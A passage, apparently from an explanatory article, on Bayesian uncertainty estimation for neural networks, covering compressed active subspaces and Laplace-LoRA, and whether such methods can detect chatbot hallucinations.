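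The method is also limited to small changes around one trained set of weights, so it could miss very different weights that fit the data equally well. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes another way to find a small number of important directions in larger networks. An earlier method, Laplace-LoRA, is closer to current language models. It estimates uncertainty only over the small set of parameters added during fine-tuning, and Edeling and Coveney describe it as improving the calibration of fine-tuned models. They leave applying their own method to such models for future work, and Highfield points out in *How Science Works* (2026) that nobody has yet shown it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.
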